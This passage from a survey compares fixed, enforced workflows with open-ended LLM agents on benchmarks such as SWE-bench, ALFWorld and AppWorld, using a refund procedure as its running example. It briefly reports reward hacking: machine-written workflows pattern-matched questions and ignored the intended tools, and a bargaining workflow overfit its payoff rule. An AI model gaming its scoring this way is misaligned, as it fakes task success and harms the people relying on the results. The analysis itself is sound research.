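| Original ReAct prompt | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| Rewritten ReAct prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
| StateFlow | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

With GPT-3.5, the rewritten prompt achieved about half of StateFlow's improvement without enforcing the order. With GPT-4, it did slightly worse than the original prompt, while StateFlow gained nine points. StateFlow cost less mainly because its prompts were shorter. The ReAct prompt used 2,043 tokens on every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction had 400. These focused instructions may also explain part of the gain in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of enforcing the order.

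The ablation gives more direct evidence that making a step compulsory helps. When Wu and colleagues removed the state for inspecting tables, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 63.7 to 57.8 percent and the share of commands that failed rose from 7 to 17 percent, even though the model could still inspect tables and its instructions for writing the query told it to do so if necessary. Removing the error state reduced success to 58.8 percent. Removing the verification state, the check at the end, reduced it only to 62.3 percent.

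StateFlow's gains were larger in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, where GPT-3.5 succeeded in 83 percent of attempts with StateFlow and 56 percent with ReAct. Most of StateFlow's failed tasks ended in the state where the model has to search for an object, whose location the procedure can't specify, and pick it up.

### The refund procedure in SOP-Agent

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Agent*, let people write a procedure as indented pseudocode in ordinary English. Software turns it into a decision graph in which each node is an action and each edge is marked either ALWAYS or IF, with a condition. In simplified form, the shop's refund procedure would look like this:

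```
ALWAYS look up the order                         [look_up_order]
  ALWAYS look up the refund policy               [look_up_policy]
    IF the policy covers the case,
       work out the amount                       [work_out_amount]
      IF the amount is above $200,
         ask a supervisor                        [ask_supervisor]
        IF the supervisor approves, pay          [pay_refund]
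          ALWAYS tell the customer               [send_message]
        IF the supervisor declines,
           tell the customer                     [send_message]
      IF the amount is $200 or less, pay         [pay_refund]
        ALWAYS tell the customer                 [send_message]
    IF the policy does not cover the case,
       tell the customer                         [send_message]
```

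Suppose a customer wants $900 back for a torn jacket. The framework first offers the model only one function, `look_up_order`, and the model fills in the order number from the customer's message. The framework then offers only `look_up_policy`, so the model can't yet call the payment function.

Once the policy arrives, the framework offers `work_out_amount` and `send_message`. It infers the model's chosen branch from the function the model calls, so it needs only one model query. This method fails if two branches use the same function. For example, if the shop sent different messages for expired claims and excluded products, a call to `send_message` would not show which branch applied. The framework would then offer placeholder functions, such as `explore_subtree_A`, and query the model again for the actual call.

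Suppose the policy covers the jacket and the amount comes back as $900. The framework now offers both `ask_supervisor` and `pay_refund`. The model should choose `ask_supervisor` because $900 is above $200, but the framework leaves that comparison to the model. The graph prevents payment before the amount is known, but a model that gets this comparison wrong can still skip the supervisor. In the refund program, code makes the comparison. It would be safer for a developer using SOP-Agent for refunds to put the same check inside the payment function.

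The framework also limits which function the model calls more tightly than it limits the arguments. In ALFWorld, the procedure was to take an object and examine it under a desk lamp, but GPT-4 sometimes took the lamp. The equivalent mistake in a refund would be to call the right function with the wrong amount.

Ye and colleagues tested SOP-Agent on 50 customer-service procedures from five industries, with 100 runs of each. With GPT-4, the agent made exactly the right series of function calls in 99.8 percent of runs. A ReAct agent that received the procedures as bullet points did so in 67.4 percent. Of nine failures Ye and colleagues examined, six came from choosing the wrong branch and three from calling a function that did not exist.

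Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. They had run SOP-Agent on draft procedures and revised the wording until it followed them reliably, which tuned the benchmark to their own system. In one telecommunications procedure, clearer conditions raised SOP-Agent's accuracy from 84 to 98 percent. One edit replaced "if the line is operational" with a condition that named the connection status, to identify which earlier result the model should use.

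The benchmark also generates its cases from the branches of each procedure, so each procedure covers all of its cases. None of the functions takes arguments. The result shows that GPT-4 could follow a carefully revised graph almost perfectly when every case fitted it. On theoretical grounds, that fit is the condition most in doubt.

SOP-Agent's lead over ReAct was much smaller on tests that Ye and colleagues had not built. Given the same examples in the prompt, SOP-Agent completed 88.8 percent of ALFWorld tasks and ReAct completed 84.3 percent. On 200 HotpotQA questions, SOP-Agent scored 46.4 percent and ReAct scored 44.8 percent.

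### What an ablation can and cannot show

An ablation can show that a part helps in a particular system with a particular model. For example, StateFlow's table-inspection state clearly helped GPT-3.5, but it may not help a newer model that already inspects tables before writing a query. The rewritten ReAct prompt even had opposite effects on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although GPT-4 came out soon after GPT-3.5.

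An ablation also can't show that a fixed procedure beats a well-tuned open-ended agent. Developers usually adjust the complete system until its parts work together, then remove one part without adjusting the rest. The resulting system is a poor substitute for an agent designed to work without that part. When MetaGPT was reduced to a single engineer, for instance, the engineer no longer received the product manager's requirements or the architect's design, and it was not instructed to write its own.

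A fair comparison would give the open-ended agent the same information, tools and checks, a similar budget, and a prompt written with as much care. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents had the same tools and retrieved information as multi-agent workflows. The single agents often matched or beat the workflows, at substantially lower cost.

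SOP-Agent's coding results also raise doubts about the value of giving agents roles. With GPT-4, a single agent following a written procedure for debugging and reflection scored 86.6 percent on HumanEval, slightly above MetaGPT's 85.9 percent. Ye and colleagues suggest that their system resembles a multi-agent one because it gives the model separate instructions at each step. If so, the separate instructions and the debugging may matter more than the roles.

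### Workflows in AgentSPEX

By 2026, developers were building more general tools for writing and running such procedures. One is *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which stores workflows in YAML, a plain-text format of labelled and indented lines. A workflow's author writes instructions in ordinary English and combines them with conditions, loops, parallel branches and calls to other workflow files. The harness controls this structure, and the model can make several tool calls while carrying out each instruction.

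The author also decides how much the model can see. An instruction marked `task` starts a new conversation, while one marked `step` continues an existing one. In a refund workflow, a `task` could have the model judge, using only the policy and the order, whether the policy covers the jacket, then save the answer for the next instruction.

AgentSPEX saves a checkpoint after each completed step, so a workflow can resume after an interruption. This would help if the system went down while a supervisor was considering a refund. The system could still pay the refund twice if it failed after making the payment but before saving the checkpoint. Developers can also replay the recorded early part of a run and change a later instruction, which lets them test that change without new variation in the earlier steps.

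The experiments include a useful comparison between advisory and enforced procedures. One baseline received all the necessary information in a single prompt. Another received the AgentSPEX workflow as text and could call tools, but chose its own steps. In the remaining condition, the harness enforced the workflow. All the results below are for GPT-5:

| Benchmark | Questions | Single prompt | Workflow as text | Enforced workflow |
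|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench (chemistry) | 213 | 85.9% | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| StemEZ (physical chemistry) | 216 | 82.9% | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 90 | 78.9% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| ELAIPBench (AI papers) | 403 | 37.2% | 33.8% | 43.7% |

On the three chemistry benchmarks, the model answered only four to six more questions correctly when the workflow was enforced than when it was given as text. The evidence from ELAIPBench, which tests understanding of full research papers, is stronger because the difference was about 40 questions. On that benchmark, the model did worse with the workflow as text than with no workflow. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest this was because it had to interpret the procedure and solve the problem at the same time.

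Enforcement also changed how much of the earlier conversation the model received, so the improvement could have come from shorter contexts, a controlled order, or both. Studies of step-level delivery can better separate these effects because they keep the procedure the same and change how it reaches the model.

AgentSPEX had a smaller advantage over established coding agents. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, it solved 77.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 76.8 percent for mini-SWE-agent and 78.0 percent for Live-SWE-agent. With Opus 4.6, it solved 77.0 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for mini-SWE-agent and 71.2 percent for Live-SWE-agent. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent was two problems with Opus 4.5 and seven with Opus 4.6. Software repair has a longer history of such comparisons, starting with the fixed pipeline Agentless.

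In a survey, 23 people compared the same agent written in AgentSPEX and in LangGraph, a framework that requires Python code. They generally found AgentSPEX easier to read and to start from, but most preferred LangGraph for complex workflows with many steps. That preference counts against AgentSPEX, which is meant for long tasks, although participants gave only their impressions and were not asked to build anything.

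### A library of Agent Operating Procedures

A company with hundreds of workflows has to keep them consistent. A shop, for example, might have separate procedures for refunds, exchanges and complaints that all begin by finding the order and confirming the customer's identity. If the shop discovers that these steps can confuse two customers with the same name, someone has to correct them in every procedure.

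Shanghooshabad's Agent Operating Procedures (AOPs), published in October 2026, address this problem by letting procedures call one another. Each procedure has a name, a description, inputs, outputs and a body of steps. The shop can write the identity check once and call it from all three procedures. The called procedure has access only to the inputs its caller passes, and returns only its declared outputs.

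The compiler looks for identical sequences of steps, and for whole procedures that seem to do the same job in different words. A person or an AI agent then decides whether to merge each pair. Merging removes duplicate work, but one team can then no longer change the shared steps without affecting others. The system therefore notifies the owners of every dependent workflow when a shared procedure changes, and they must review their workflows again before adopting the change.

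A single generic executor runs all the procedures, so a developer can create a new agent by supplying a procedure and a list of permitted tools, without writing new control software. Shanghooshabad's executor follows the procedure step by step, calls a model only where the procedure specifies one, and blocks tools outside the declared scope. A simple executor could hand the whole procedure to a model, but the procedure would then be only advisory.

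AOPs also come with a classification of how much control the model has:

- Level 0: the procedure uses no model.
- Level 1: a model may supply information, but ordinary code evaluates every condition.
- Level 2: a model selects and combines existing procedures.
- Level 3: a model writes a new procedure, which must pass the compiler's checks before it runs.

The refund program would be at Level 1 if it stored the model's "yes" or "no" and then tested that value. The SOP-Agent version would need rewriting to qualify, because the model itself judges whether the amount is above $200. Shanghooshabad expects the vast majority of production workflows to be at Level 0 or 1, particularly in regulated fields such as finance.

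The case for AOPs so far rests on proofs and a worked example about monthly account statements. Shanghooshabad leaves a full empirical study for later. The proofs assume that developers describe each step accurately. If a developer labelled a step as a database query when it also issued a refund, the compiler would accept it.

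## Experiments that compare fixed workflows with agents that choose their own steps

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 19 tasks to compare fixed workflows with agents that had the same model and tools but chose their own steps. The workflows were more accurate on average and cost less than half as much. However, only the workflows had weeks of hand tuning.

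### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

In this framework, developers describe each operation as a function with named inputs, an output and a short explanation in English. Some functions run ordinary code, while others are "pseudo-tools", which the system calls like any other tool but which send their inputs to a language model in a fresh prompt. In the refund procedure, an ordinary tool would look up the order, and a pseudo-tool could decide whether the policy covers the case, using only the policy, the order and the customer's reason.

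Kumar and colleagues compared four approaches, all with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025:

- Fixed workflow: hand-written Python code calls the tools along a path set in advance.
- ReAct loop: the model has the same tools and chooses each call itself.
- Single call: the model gets the loop's prompt but no tools, and answers at once.
- Tuned single call: the model has no tools, but the researchers improved the prompt by hand and sometimes used a second call to extract the answer.

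The table gives the share of correct answers for ten of the tasks and the averages for all 19:

| Task | Fixed workflow | ReAct loop | Single call | Tuned single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Tracking moved objects | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Medical records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Airline baggage fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
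| Medical formulas | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Word problems with tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Date understanding | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| **Average of all 19** | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| **Average cost per 100 cases** | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 | $0.46 |

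The workflows beat the loop on 12 tasks and lost on seven. Two of the wins, on financial reports and income tax, account for just over half of the workflows' advantage. Without them, the workflows average 0.64 and the loop 0.60. Tax calculations suit a workflow because the same rules apply to every case and someone can order them in advance. The loop's largest wins were on the date and penguin questions, by 0.09 each. A single call beat both methods on the penguin questions, so dividing such short problems into steps probably lowered scores.

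The workflow's cost advantage was more consistent, as it was cheaper than the loop on every task, though by only one cent per 100 cases on medical records.

Retail customer service is the task closest to the refund example. The system talks to a customer over several turns and changes orders and accounts. The workflow used a model call to route each case to one of several variants. It completed 52 percent of cases and the agent loop completed 56 percent, a difference of about two cases out of 54. The workflow cost about a third less, but there is no sign that it served customers better.

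### How much of the gain comes from fixing the steps

Building these systems took about six weeks. Each researcher took one to three benchmarks and adjusted the tools, prompts and workflows on practice data before testing them on new cases. The loop used the finished tools, but its prompt was generated automatically from the task description and did not include the procedure that the workflow's author had worked out. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of providing good steps and enforcing them. In the AgentSPEX tests, which also gave an agent the workflow as text, the differences on chemistry questions were smaller.

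Knowing the steps seems to matter a good deal. The tuned single call matched the loop's average of 0.56 at less than a third of the cost. According to Kumar and colleagues, much of its improvement over the default prompt came from instructions that suggested a procedure, and without them its average fell to 0.50. The tuned call could not do the medical-records and retail tasks, which require access to outside systems. On the other 17 tasks, where the question contained everything the model needed, the tuned call averaged 0.62, the workflows 0.63 and the loop 0.55, so a suggested procedure did almost as well as an enforced one.

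The loop may also have been weaker than necessary. Its tool calls often failed because their syntax or content was wrong. Tuning could reduce these errors, but it is slow and expensive, and some badly planned runs cost hundreds of dollars. In a separate set of experiments, the loop scored zero with DeepSeek models because they wrote tool calls in a format that the software did not recognise. That fault can't explain the main results, where the loop scored well above zero. But on a set of murder mysteries, the loop scored 0.62 in one comparison and 0.48 in another, both with hand-built tools. This difference is larger than the average gap between the loop and the workflows.

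Another variant, in which the model wrote and then ran a complete program for each case, averaged only 0.49. It scored 0.67 on tracking moved objects, beating both the workflow and the loop, but 0.02 on questions about basketball salary rules. A person who writes one workflow for a whole task can test it on many cases and fix it, whereas a program written for a single case is run without that testing.

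### Workflows written by machines

Because hand tuning helped so much, Kumar and colleagues also had models tune the workflow. In their most successful method, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the workflow's code, a sample of failed cases, the cost of each step and a history of earlier edits. It then proposes a new version. The software keeps the edit if accuracy rises on the training cases, or if accuracy stays the same there and rises on a second set.

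Models can also write the pseudo-tools. One model labels each reasoning step in recorded runs with a short description, such as "verify suspect alibi", and merges labels that mean the same thing. It then turns up to five of the most common kinds of step into pseudo-tools.

The researchers tried this on eight of the tasks. Three of them, planning trips, scheduling meetings and applying the basketball rules, turned out to be solvable by ordinary code without any model calls, so the table also gives averages for the other five:

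| Who chose the steps | Who wrote the tools | Average, eight tasks | Average, other five | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a fixed workflow | People | 0.55 | 0.64 | $0.49 |
| The model, in a ReAct loop | People | 0.44 | 0.52 | $1.15 |
| The model, in a ReAct loop | A model | 0.54 | 0.64 | $11.17 |
| A model, in a fixed workflow | People | 0.69 | 0.70 | $0.37 |
| A model, in a fixed workflow | A model | 0.76 | 0.67 | $0.73 |

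Most of the improvement from 0.55 to 0.76 came from the three tasks that code could solve. On the other five, the same combination gained only 0.03. Even that gain may be overstated, because the scores for machine-written workflows come from whichever version did best on the second set, which had as few as 35 cases, while the hand-built workflows were tested on new cases.

On the three tasks that needed no model, the machine-written programs sometimes ran to hundreds of steps. They extracted values from the question by pattern matching, searched for a solution, and did not use the tools the designers had provided. Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, although most of the programs also worked on new cases. Plain code is often the best way to do a calculation, but a refund workflow built this way could fail on an unusual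 message, because customers don't follow a template as benchmark questions tend to.

### Earlier searches for workflows

The idea of having a machine write the workflow goes back at least to Hu, Lu and Clune's *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). They apply Sutton's bitter lesson to workflow design, arguing that learned designs will replace hand-made ones. In their method, often called ADAS, GPT-4 writes an agent as a Python function, tests it, and stores the code and score in an archive that it reads before writing the next. After 30 rounds, with GPT-3.5 running the agents, the best design solved 53.4 percent of maths problems, compared with 39.0 percent for the best hand-made design. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only three points, within the margin of error.

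*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches a tree in which each node is a complete workflow. The software selects a promising workflow, Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes a single change to it, and the score from five test runs guides later selections. The resulting workflows averaged 80.3 percent on six benchmarks when run with GPT-4o-mini. A single call to the model averaged 72.8 percent, and the best hand-made method, which takes a vote among five answers, averaged 76.0 percent. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues also reran ADAS, which averaged 67.2 percent, lower than the single call.

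All the hand-made methods in these two studies are preset ways of prompting a model, and none is an agent that chooses its own tools. So the results show that search can improve a workflow, but not that a workflow is a better choice than such an agent.

Both studies also found that the best workflow depends on the model. On programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7 percent with a workflow that AFlow found using GPT-4o-mini, and 90.8 percent with one that it found using DeepSeek-V2.5. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 did best with an elaborate feedback mechanism, while more advanced models did better with a simpler one. A firm that changes models may therefore have to search for a new workflow.

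Some newer systems write a workflow for each case instead of using a single fixed design. *OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with GPT-5 on a mixture of 120 coding, maths and reading questions. AFlow's single workflow scored 90 percent on the coding questions and zero on the rest, an extreme example of poor case coverage. However, AFlow's designers meant it for one kind of task at a time. Writing a new workflow for each question raised the overall score to 89.6 percent. This figure is hard to interpret because the system checked its attempts against the correct answers and repaired the failures on the same questions.

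In *FlowSteer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to build a workflow for each problem, one edit at a time, with software checking every edit. Another model then runs the workflow. When Claude Opus 4.5 ran the workflows, its average score on twelve benchmarks rose from 78.4 to 87.2 percent. Evidently, a strong model from late 2025 can still do better with added structure than on its own, at least on exam-style questions.

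### What machine writing costs

Machine-written workflows are cheap to produce. For medical calculations, Kumar and colleagues generated pseudo-tools in about ten minutes for roughly $0.30, and accuracy rose from 58.2 to 66.4 percent. *AFlow*'s search costs more but is still inexpensive. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one search of up to 20 rounds.

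These sums leave out the cost of preparing cases with known answers, which the search needs to score each attempt. A shop would have to collect past refund requests and establish the right decision for each, including the awkward ones. The people who know the exceptions would label examples instead of writing the procedure. Even then, the search may find nothing. In nine of 30 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly failed to produce an edit that could be applied.

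Parmar (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Execution*, describes an agent that explores the available tools and then writes a workflow, without a scored search. The task was to copy an inventory of a large computer cluster into a database. The agent used about 54,000 tokens to design a 67-step workflow, which then ran without a model. Starting each run took about 150 tokens. Parmar estimates that an agent doing the job from scratch would need 1.25 million tokens per run, but did not measure this. The estimate assumes about 2,000 separate steps, and an agent that could write a loop in code would need far fewer. Parmar's workflow format deliberately excludes conditional branches, so it could not express the rule about refunds above $200.

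*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a similar method used in production, where software turns behaviour that has worked repeatedly into deterministic workflows. Over eight months, costs fell by more than 70 percent while the volume of work doubled. These figures come from one organisation, without a comparison group. The savings would be smaller where most incidents are new.

### Who can read the result

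Hu and colleagues argue that writing agents as code makes them easier to read, debug and audit. This is plausible for something as short as the refund program. Kumar and colleagues also record every edit and the model's reason for it, but they acknowledge that some of their learned programs work against these goals, and they leave auditing them to later research.

The difficulty grows when a model keeps revising the code. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in GLEE, a competition in which agents bargain, negotiate and persuade. GPT-5.5 rewrote the entry's workflows between games over 725 iterations, but they stayed fixed during each game. Early on, a model made about one in eleven of the decisions that did not involve writing a message. After iteration 90, code made nearly all of them, usually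 in under a millisecond.

A reviewer can trace any one of these decisions exactly, which is impossible with a model's judgement. The whole procedure is harder to understand, since a single bargaining move takes an average of 38 strategy checks. The revisions also followed the scoring rule closely. The competition rewarded only a player's own payoff, and the final bargaining workflow claimed 55 percent for itself in all 63 recorded situations where its opening rule applied. A shop that scored refund workflows by money saved might get one that refuses valid claims. Fu and colleagues say controlled comparisons are still needed to measure the gains, so first place does not show that the workflow would beat an open-ended GPT-5.5.

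### A minimal loop against specialised harnesses

The strongest results for open-ended agents come from *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its framework, JAZ, adds very little to the basic agent loop. The model writes Python in a running session and can start further agents from that code. The model's instructions, inputs and full history are variables in the session, so it can search them or pass them to another agent without copying them out.

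They compared JAZ with two specialised harnesses. Letta gives an agent a searchable memory, and they tested it on StuLife, a sequence of 1,284 tasks that simulates a student's year. ACE improves an agent's instructions as it works, and they tested it on 417 tasks from AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone and computer apps. GPT-5.4 nano did all the tasks, and on AppWorld the larger GPT-5.4 directed the improvement.

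| Benchmark | System | Tasks passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| StuLife | JAZ | 74.1% | $15.60 |
| StuLife | Letta, less searching | 71.0% | $45.10 |
| StuLife | Letta, more searching | 72.8% | $93.80 |
| AppWorld | JAZ | 74.2% | $20.90 |
| AppWorld | ACE, learning from a tenth of the training tasks | 69.9% | $30.60 |
| AppWorld | ACE, learning from all of them | 74.9% | $116.10 |

JAZ had a larger lead on the 207 StuLife tasks that depend on something from more than 50 tasks earlier. It passed 72.5 percent of them, while Letta's best result was 66.6 percent. One exam question concerned a lecture from 291 tasks earlier. JAZ answered it correctly in five of six runs by searching its history for the exact terms. Letta's search tool returned similar but irrelevant messages, and Letta answered correctly in four of twelve runs.

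ACE is closer to a fixed workflow than JAZ. After each attempt, one model call reviews the whole run and another adds lessons to the instructions. In JAZ, the top-level agent decided how many tasks to hand out at once, read only the parts of failed runs it chose, and wrote new tools in five of six trials. Li and colleagues conclude that hand-designed workflows become rigid when their assumptions stop holding, and that a strong model with enough freedom can recover the lost flexibility.

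This fits Sutton's argument. But Letta and ACE organise an agent's memory and learning, and neither contains a rule like the one requiring a supervisor to approve large refunds, so the results don't apply to such rules.

JAZ also had more procedure than its description as "minimal" implies. When the context was nearly full, the agent received instructions to hand the remaining work to another agent, along with a code template for doing so. On AppWorld, the prompt outlined the improvement process. Software also made the agent continue if it tried to stop before attempting every task. The successful system was an open-ended agent with an advisory procedure and an enforced final check.

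A comparison in the same study shows how agents can gradually lose an advisory procedure. Li and colleagues tested a version in which agents could start other agents but had to copy out their instructions by hand, and the prompt told them to do so word for word. After several handovers, the agents had lost or garbled important parts, including the instruction to keep a history, and the pass rate on the long-recall tasks was only 38.5 percent. The rule about supervisors could be lost in the same way if it existed only in such a prompt.

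### Comparisons with newer models and with plain scripts

Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, to translate a large physics program from Fortran to C++. They used two arrangements. In the first, a simple loop, an author agent writes code and a reviewer agent checks it, for up to five cycles. These agents choose their own tool calls, but software limits the number of calls and blocks a call that keeps failing. In the second, a multi-agent workflow, many agents translate files in parallel and one combines the results.

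Across 14 experiments, the simple loop completed about as many files as the multi-agent workflow at roughly a third of the cost per file. Both arrangements contain fixed structure, so the experiments don't test how agents perform without it, but the result suggests that developers should add structure sparingly, even with strong models. Dhruv and colleagues kept firm control where mistakes would matter most. Each stage ends with a numerical comparison against the original program, and only a person can approve moving to the next stage.

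Some tasks can be automated without a model. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an autonomous agent with a conventional automation script on a healthcare task. The two were equally reliable, but the agent cost $0.187 per report and the script $0.030. The agent used deterministic tools for filtering, extraction and duplicate checks, so ordinary code did most of the critical work in both systems. The task used a single portal with a fairly stable interface, so the experiment barely tested whether the agent could adapt to changes that would break the script.

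## Software repair: a fixed pipeline and its successors, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, software repair researchers have run fixed procedures and open-ended agents on the same bug reports with successive models. The resulting public record is unusually long and gives some idea of whether a fixed procedure keeps its advantage as models improve.

### The task

Most of these comparisons use SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues on the code-sharing site GitHub. The system receives the text of an issue, usually a bug report, and the Python project it concerns. It must produce a patch, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark then runs tests the system has not seen. A patch succeeds if it fixes the reported problem without breaking anything the tests cover.

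The full benchmark has 2,294 issues from twelve projects. Researchers more often use SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues, or SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues that human developers checked.

### How Agentless works

A team at the University of Illinois released Agentless in July 2024. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that the agents of the time misused their tools, wandered among too many possible actions, and failed to discard misleading information, so an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Their pipeline therefore leaves the model no choice about what to do next:

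1. **Files.** The model sees an indented list of the project's folders and files and names the likeliest culprits. A separate search looks for code that resembles the issue's text. Software combines the two results and keeps three files.
2. **Functions.** The model sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the ones worth examining.
3. **Lines.** The model reads the code it picked and says where to edit. It does this four times, which gives four sets of locations.
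4. **Patches.** For each set, the model sees the chosen lines with ten lines of context on either side and writes ten patches, making 40 in all.
5. **Reproduction test.** The model writes 40 tests that are meant to trigger the bug. Software runs them on the original code, discards those that fail to trigger it, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. **Selection.** Software runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then applies the reproduction test, or skips it if no patch passes. The most common surviving patch wins.

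The first three steps progressively narrow the code the model considers. Step 1 leaves about 3,400 lines, and in 82 percent of issues these include every place the developers edited. Step 2 leaves about 700 lines, which include every such place in 58 percent of issues. Each set of locations from step 3 has about 180 lines and includes them all in roughly 49 percent. Agentless cannot return to an earlier step, so it cannot recover code that the model drops at step 2, although a patch elsewhere can sometimes fix the same bug.

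Narrowing the search within files before choosing lines still helped. When Xia and colleagues let the model go straight from files to lines, it found the right places slightly less often, and choosing the lines cost three times as much.

### The results in 2024

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 Lite issues, or 32.0 percent, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent, which chooses when to read files, edit them and run commands, solved 55 with the same model at $2.53 per issue. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-agent solved 69 at $1.62 per issue.

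No other open-source system beat Agentless, but AutoCodeRover came close, solving 92 issues with GPT-4o. AutoCodeRover lets the model search the code with special tools. Several closed commercial systems did better than both, and the best solved 129.

Much of Agentless's success came from producing many patches and testing them, not from the order of its steps. When Xia and colleagues chose among the 40 patches by majority vote alone, the pipeline solved 77 issues. Adding the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction test raised it to 96. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *PatchPilot* that SWE-agent had no stage for validating its patches. The gap between 77 and SWE-agent's 55 is therefore a better guide to what the fixed path contributed, though even the 77 relied on a vote among 40 attempts. A developer could also run an open-ended agent several times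 and choose among its patches in the same way.

The pipeline also failed to select a correct patch for 30 of the 126 issues where at least one of the 40 patches was correct. The reproduction tests were often wrong. The model produced a test that triggered the reported bug for 213 issues, but only 94 of these tests indicated that the developers' own fix resolved it.

Agentless did about as well as the closed commercial agents when the issue's text gave some clue about where the bug was. When it gave none, the commercial agents did better, which Xia and colleagues attribute to those agents' more complex code-search tools. The pipeline's way of finding code suited most bug reports but not all, a small example of imperfect case coverage.

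### Pipelines and open loops with newer models

Li and colleagues built PatchPilot to improve on Agentless while keeping a fixed workflow. When a patch fails its tests, PatchPilot sends it back to the model with the results for revision. If a whole batch of patches passes no new test, PatchPilot goes back to searching for the bug's location. A developer has to foresee the need to return to an earlier step like this. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revision raised the number of Lite issues solved from 125 to 136.

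By then the open-ended agents had caught up. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows some of them:

| Model | Fixed pipelines | Open-ended agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Agentless 38.8% | SWE-agent 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Agentless 50.8%, PatchPilot 53.6% | SWE-agent with added tools 49.0%, OpenHands 53.0% |
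| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | none listed | mini-SWE-agent 64.9%, OpenHands 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | none listed | mini-SWE-agent 76.8%, OpenHands 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | none listed | mini-SWE-agent 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | none listed | mini-SWE-agent 82.6% |

Agentless led SWE-agent by more than 15 percentage points when both used GPT-4o, but PatchPilot led OpenHands by only 0.6 points (three issues out of 500) when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The PatchPilot pipeline's remaining advantage was its price of $0.99 per issue, compared with $2.19 for OpenHands.

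Mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down version of SWE-agent in about 100 lines of Python, leaves nearly all the planning to the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 5.5 percentage points fewer issues than OpenHands, which has a much richer set of tools, but with Opus 4.5 the difference was only 0.8 points. This is roughly what Sutton's bitter lesson would predict, since the better model depended less on the software around it. However, the settings were not the same throughout, and changing how much Opus 4.5 reasoned before acting moved mini-SWE-agent's score by 2.4 points, three times the difference from OpenHands.

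A minimal loop can also fall short. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, GPT-5 scored 33.9 percent with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6 percent with OpenAI's Codex. Among 20 models tested with at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points.

The survey concludes that structured pipelines can outperform agents when the goal is narrow and software can check the result. In software repair, its evidence comes from 2024 models. Where the table has an empty cell, the survey lists no pipeline result for that model, so a pipeline might still do well with it.

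### Trouble with the benchmark

The later scores are harder to interpret because SWE-bench has faults. In 2024, Xia and colleagues read all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3 percent contained the exact patch, 5 percent suggested a misleading solution, and 10 percent left out information the system needed. Removing these issues barely changed the ranking of systems. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to try to address the same kind of problem.

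In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using that set too. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI audited 27.6 percent of the issues, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 of the full 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. In one example, the developers' original change fixed three separate problems and the hidden tests check all three, but the task describes only one, so a model can do exactly what the task asks and still fail.

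The other fault is contamination, because the projects are public and many companies train their models on them. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix for some issues. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorization, which would help both a pipeline and an open loop. Memorization could also hide differences between the two, since a model that has memorized the fix hardly needs a good way of finding the bug.

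The flawed tests limit what readers can learn from the highest scores in the table. If the tests for about 82 issues reject some correct patches, a system that had not seen the original fixes would struggle to score far above 84 percent. GPT-5.5 already scores 82.6 percent, which leaves little room for a better harness to raise the score.

### From fixed steps to fixed checks

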